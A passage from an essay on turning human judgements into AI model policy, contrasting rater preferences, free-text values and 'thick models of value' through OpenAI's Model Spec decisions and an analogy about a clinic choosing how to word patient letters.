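OpenAI did not adopt every change that the participants' judgements supported. It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, saying that the change was in line with its intentions but needed more research and product work. It rejected political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. People who rate one response at a time can't easily judge that risk, because a single tailored message may look helpful even though millions of them could distort an election.

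I think a developer is entitled to overrule raters for a reason like that, provided it says so. Still, someone has to turn the raters' judgements into a proposed rule and someone has to decide whether to accept it, and in this case the company did both. A written policy at least lets outsiders see the result and argue with it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the policy as an evolving document that the company revises in light of deployment and public feedback, so the company may later accept an objection it rejects now.

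The clinic's manager has the same power on a smaller scale. If most doctors choose letters that play down the need for a scan, she may refuse to make that a rule. She should then record her reasons, so that a doctor who sees patients missing appointments or turning up terrified can reopen the question.

### Recording which value was at stake

Suppose two doctors always choose the gentle draft of a letter. One wants to comfort patients. The other has noticed that frightened patients stop reading and miss the instruction to ring. Their choices are identical, but if the patient were an oncologist who would read every word, the first doctor would still want a gentle letter and the second would see no need for one.

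Edelman and colleagues object, because of cases like this, that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. Without those reasons, a record of choices gives little guidance when circumstances change. Optimisation makes this worse because it keeps producing outputs unlike the ones people judged.

They are almost as critical of values written as plain text. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could give them, which helps her pass, or refuse, which helps her learn. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which kind of help matters, and adding "but be safe" or "but be honest" can have unforeseen effects on other requests. Free text also allows slogans. And when someone accepts a value that a model suggested, the text won't show whether she already held it.

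The proposed alternative is *thick models of value*, which give values a definite structure. A thick model might require each value to include a justification or a description of the situations it applies to. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. People answer with considerations such as kindness or support, whereas a simple vote might have produced only "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Some thick models also describe what makes one value an improvement on another. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

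A defender of preferences could reply that a well-chosen set of choices may identify a value that a single choice leaves unclear. The clinic could show both doctors two letters to the oncologist, one gentle and one brisk, and they would probably choose differently. Xia and colleagues use a similar idea to recover dimensions missing from a rubric by analysing overall preferences. On this view, the problem is asking too few questions, and a structured theory of value only adds assumptions that may be wrong. For example, if the clinic's form had boxes only for "comfort" and "comprehension", a doctor worried that a neighbour might read the letter aloud would have no box to tick.

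This reply works for distinctions that somebody has thought of testing. The clinic would show its doctors a letter to an oncologist only if it already suspected that their reasons differed, and the easiest way to find that out is to ask them. Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so a clinic could not simply install one. It can much more easily keep the two drafts, the doctor's choice and her stated reason together with any rule it derives from them. If the rule later produces a letter that strikes everyone as wrong, the manager can go back to the original case and work out whether the rule misdescribed what the doctor wanted or the new letter raises something she had never considered.
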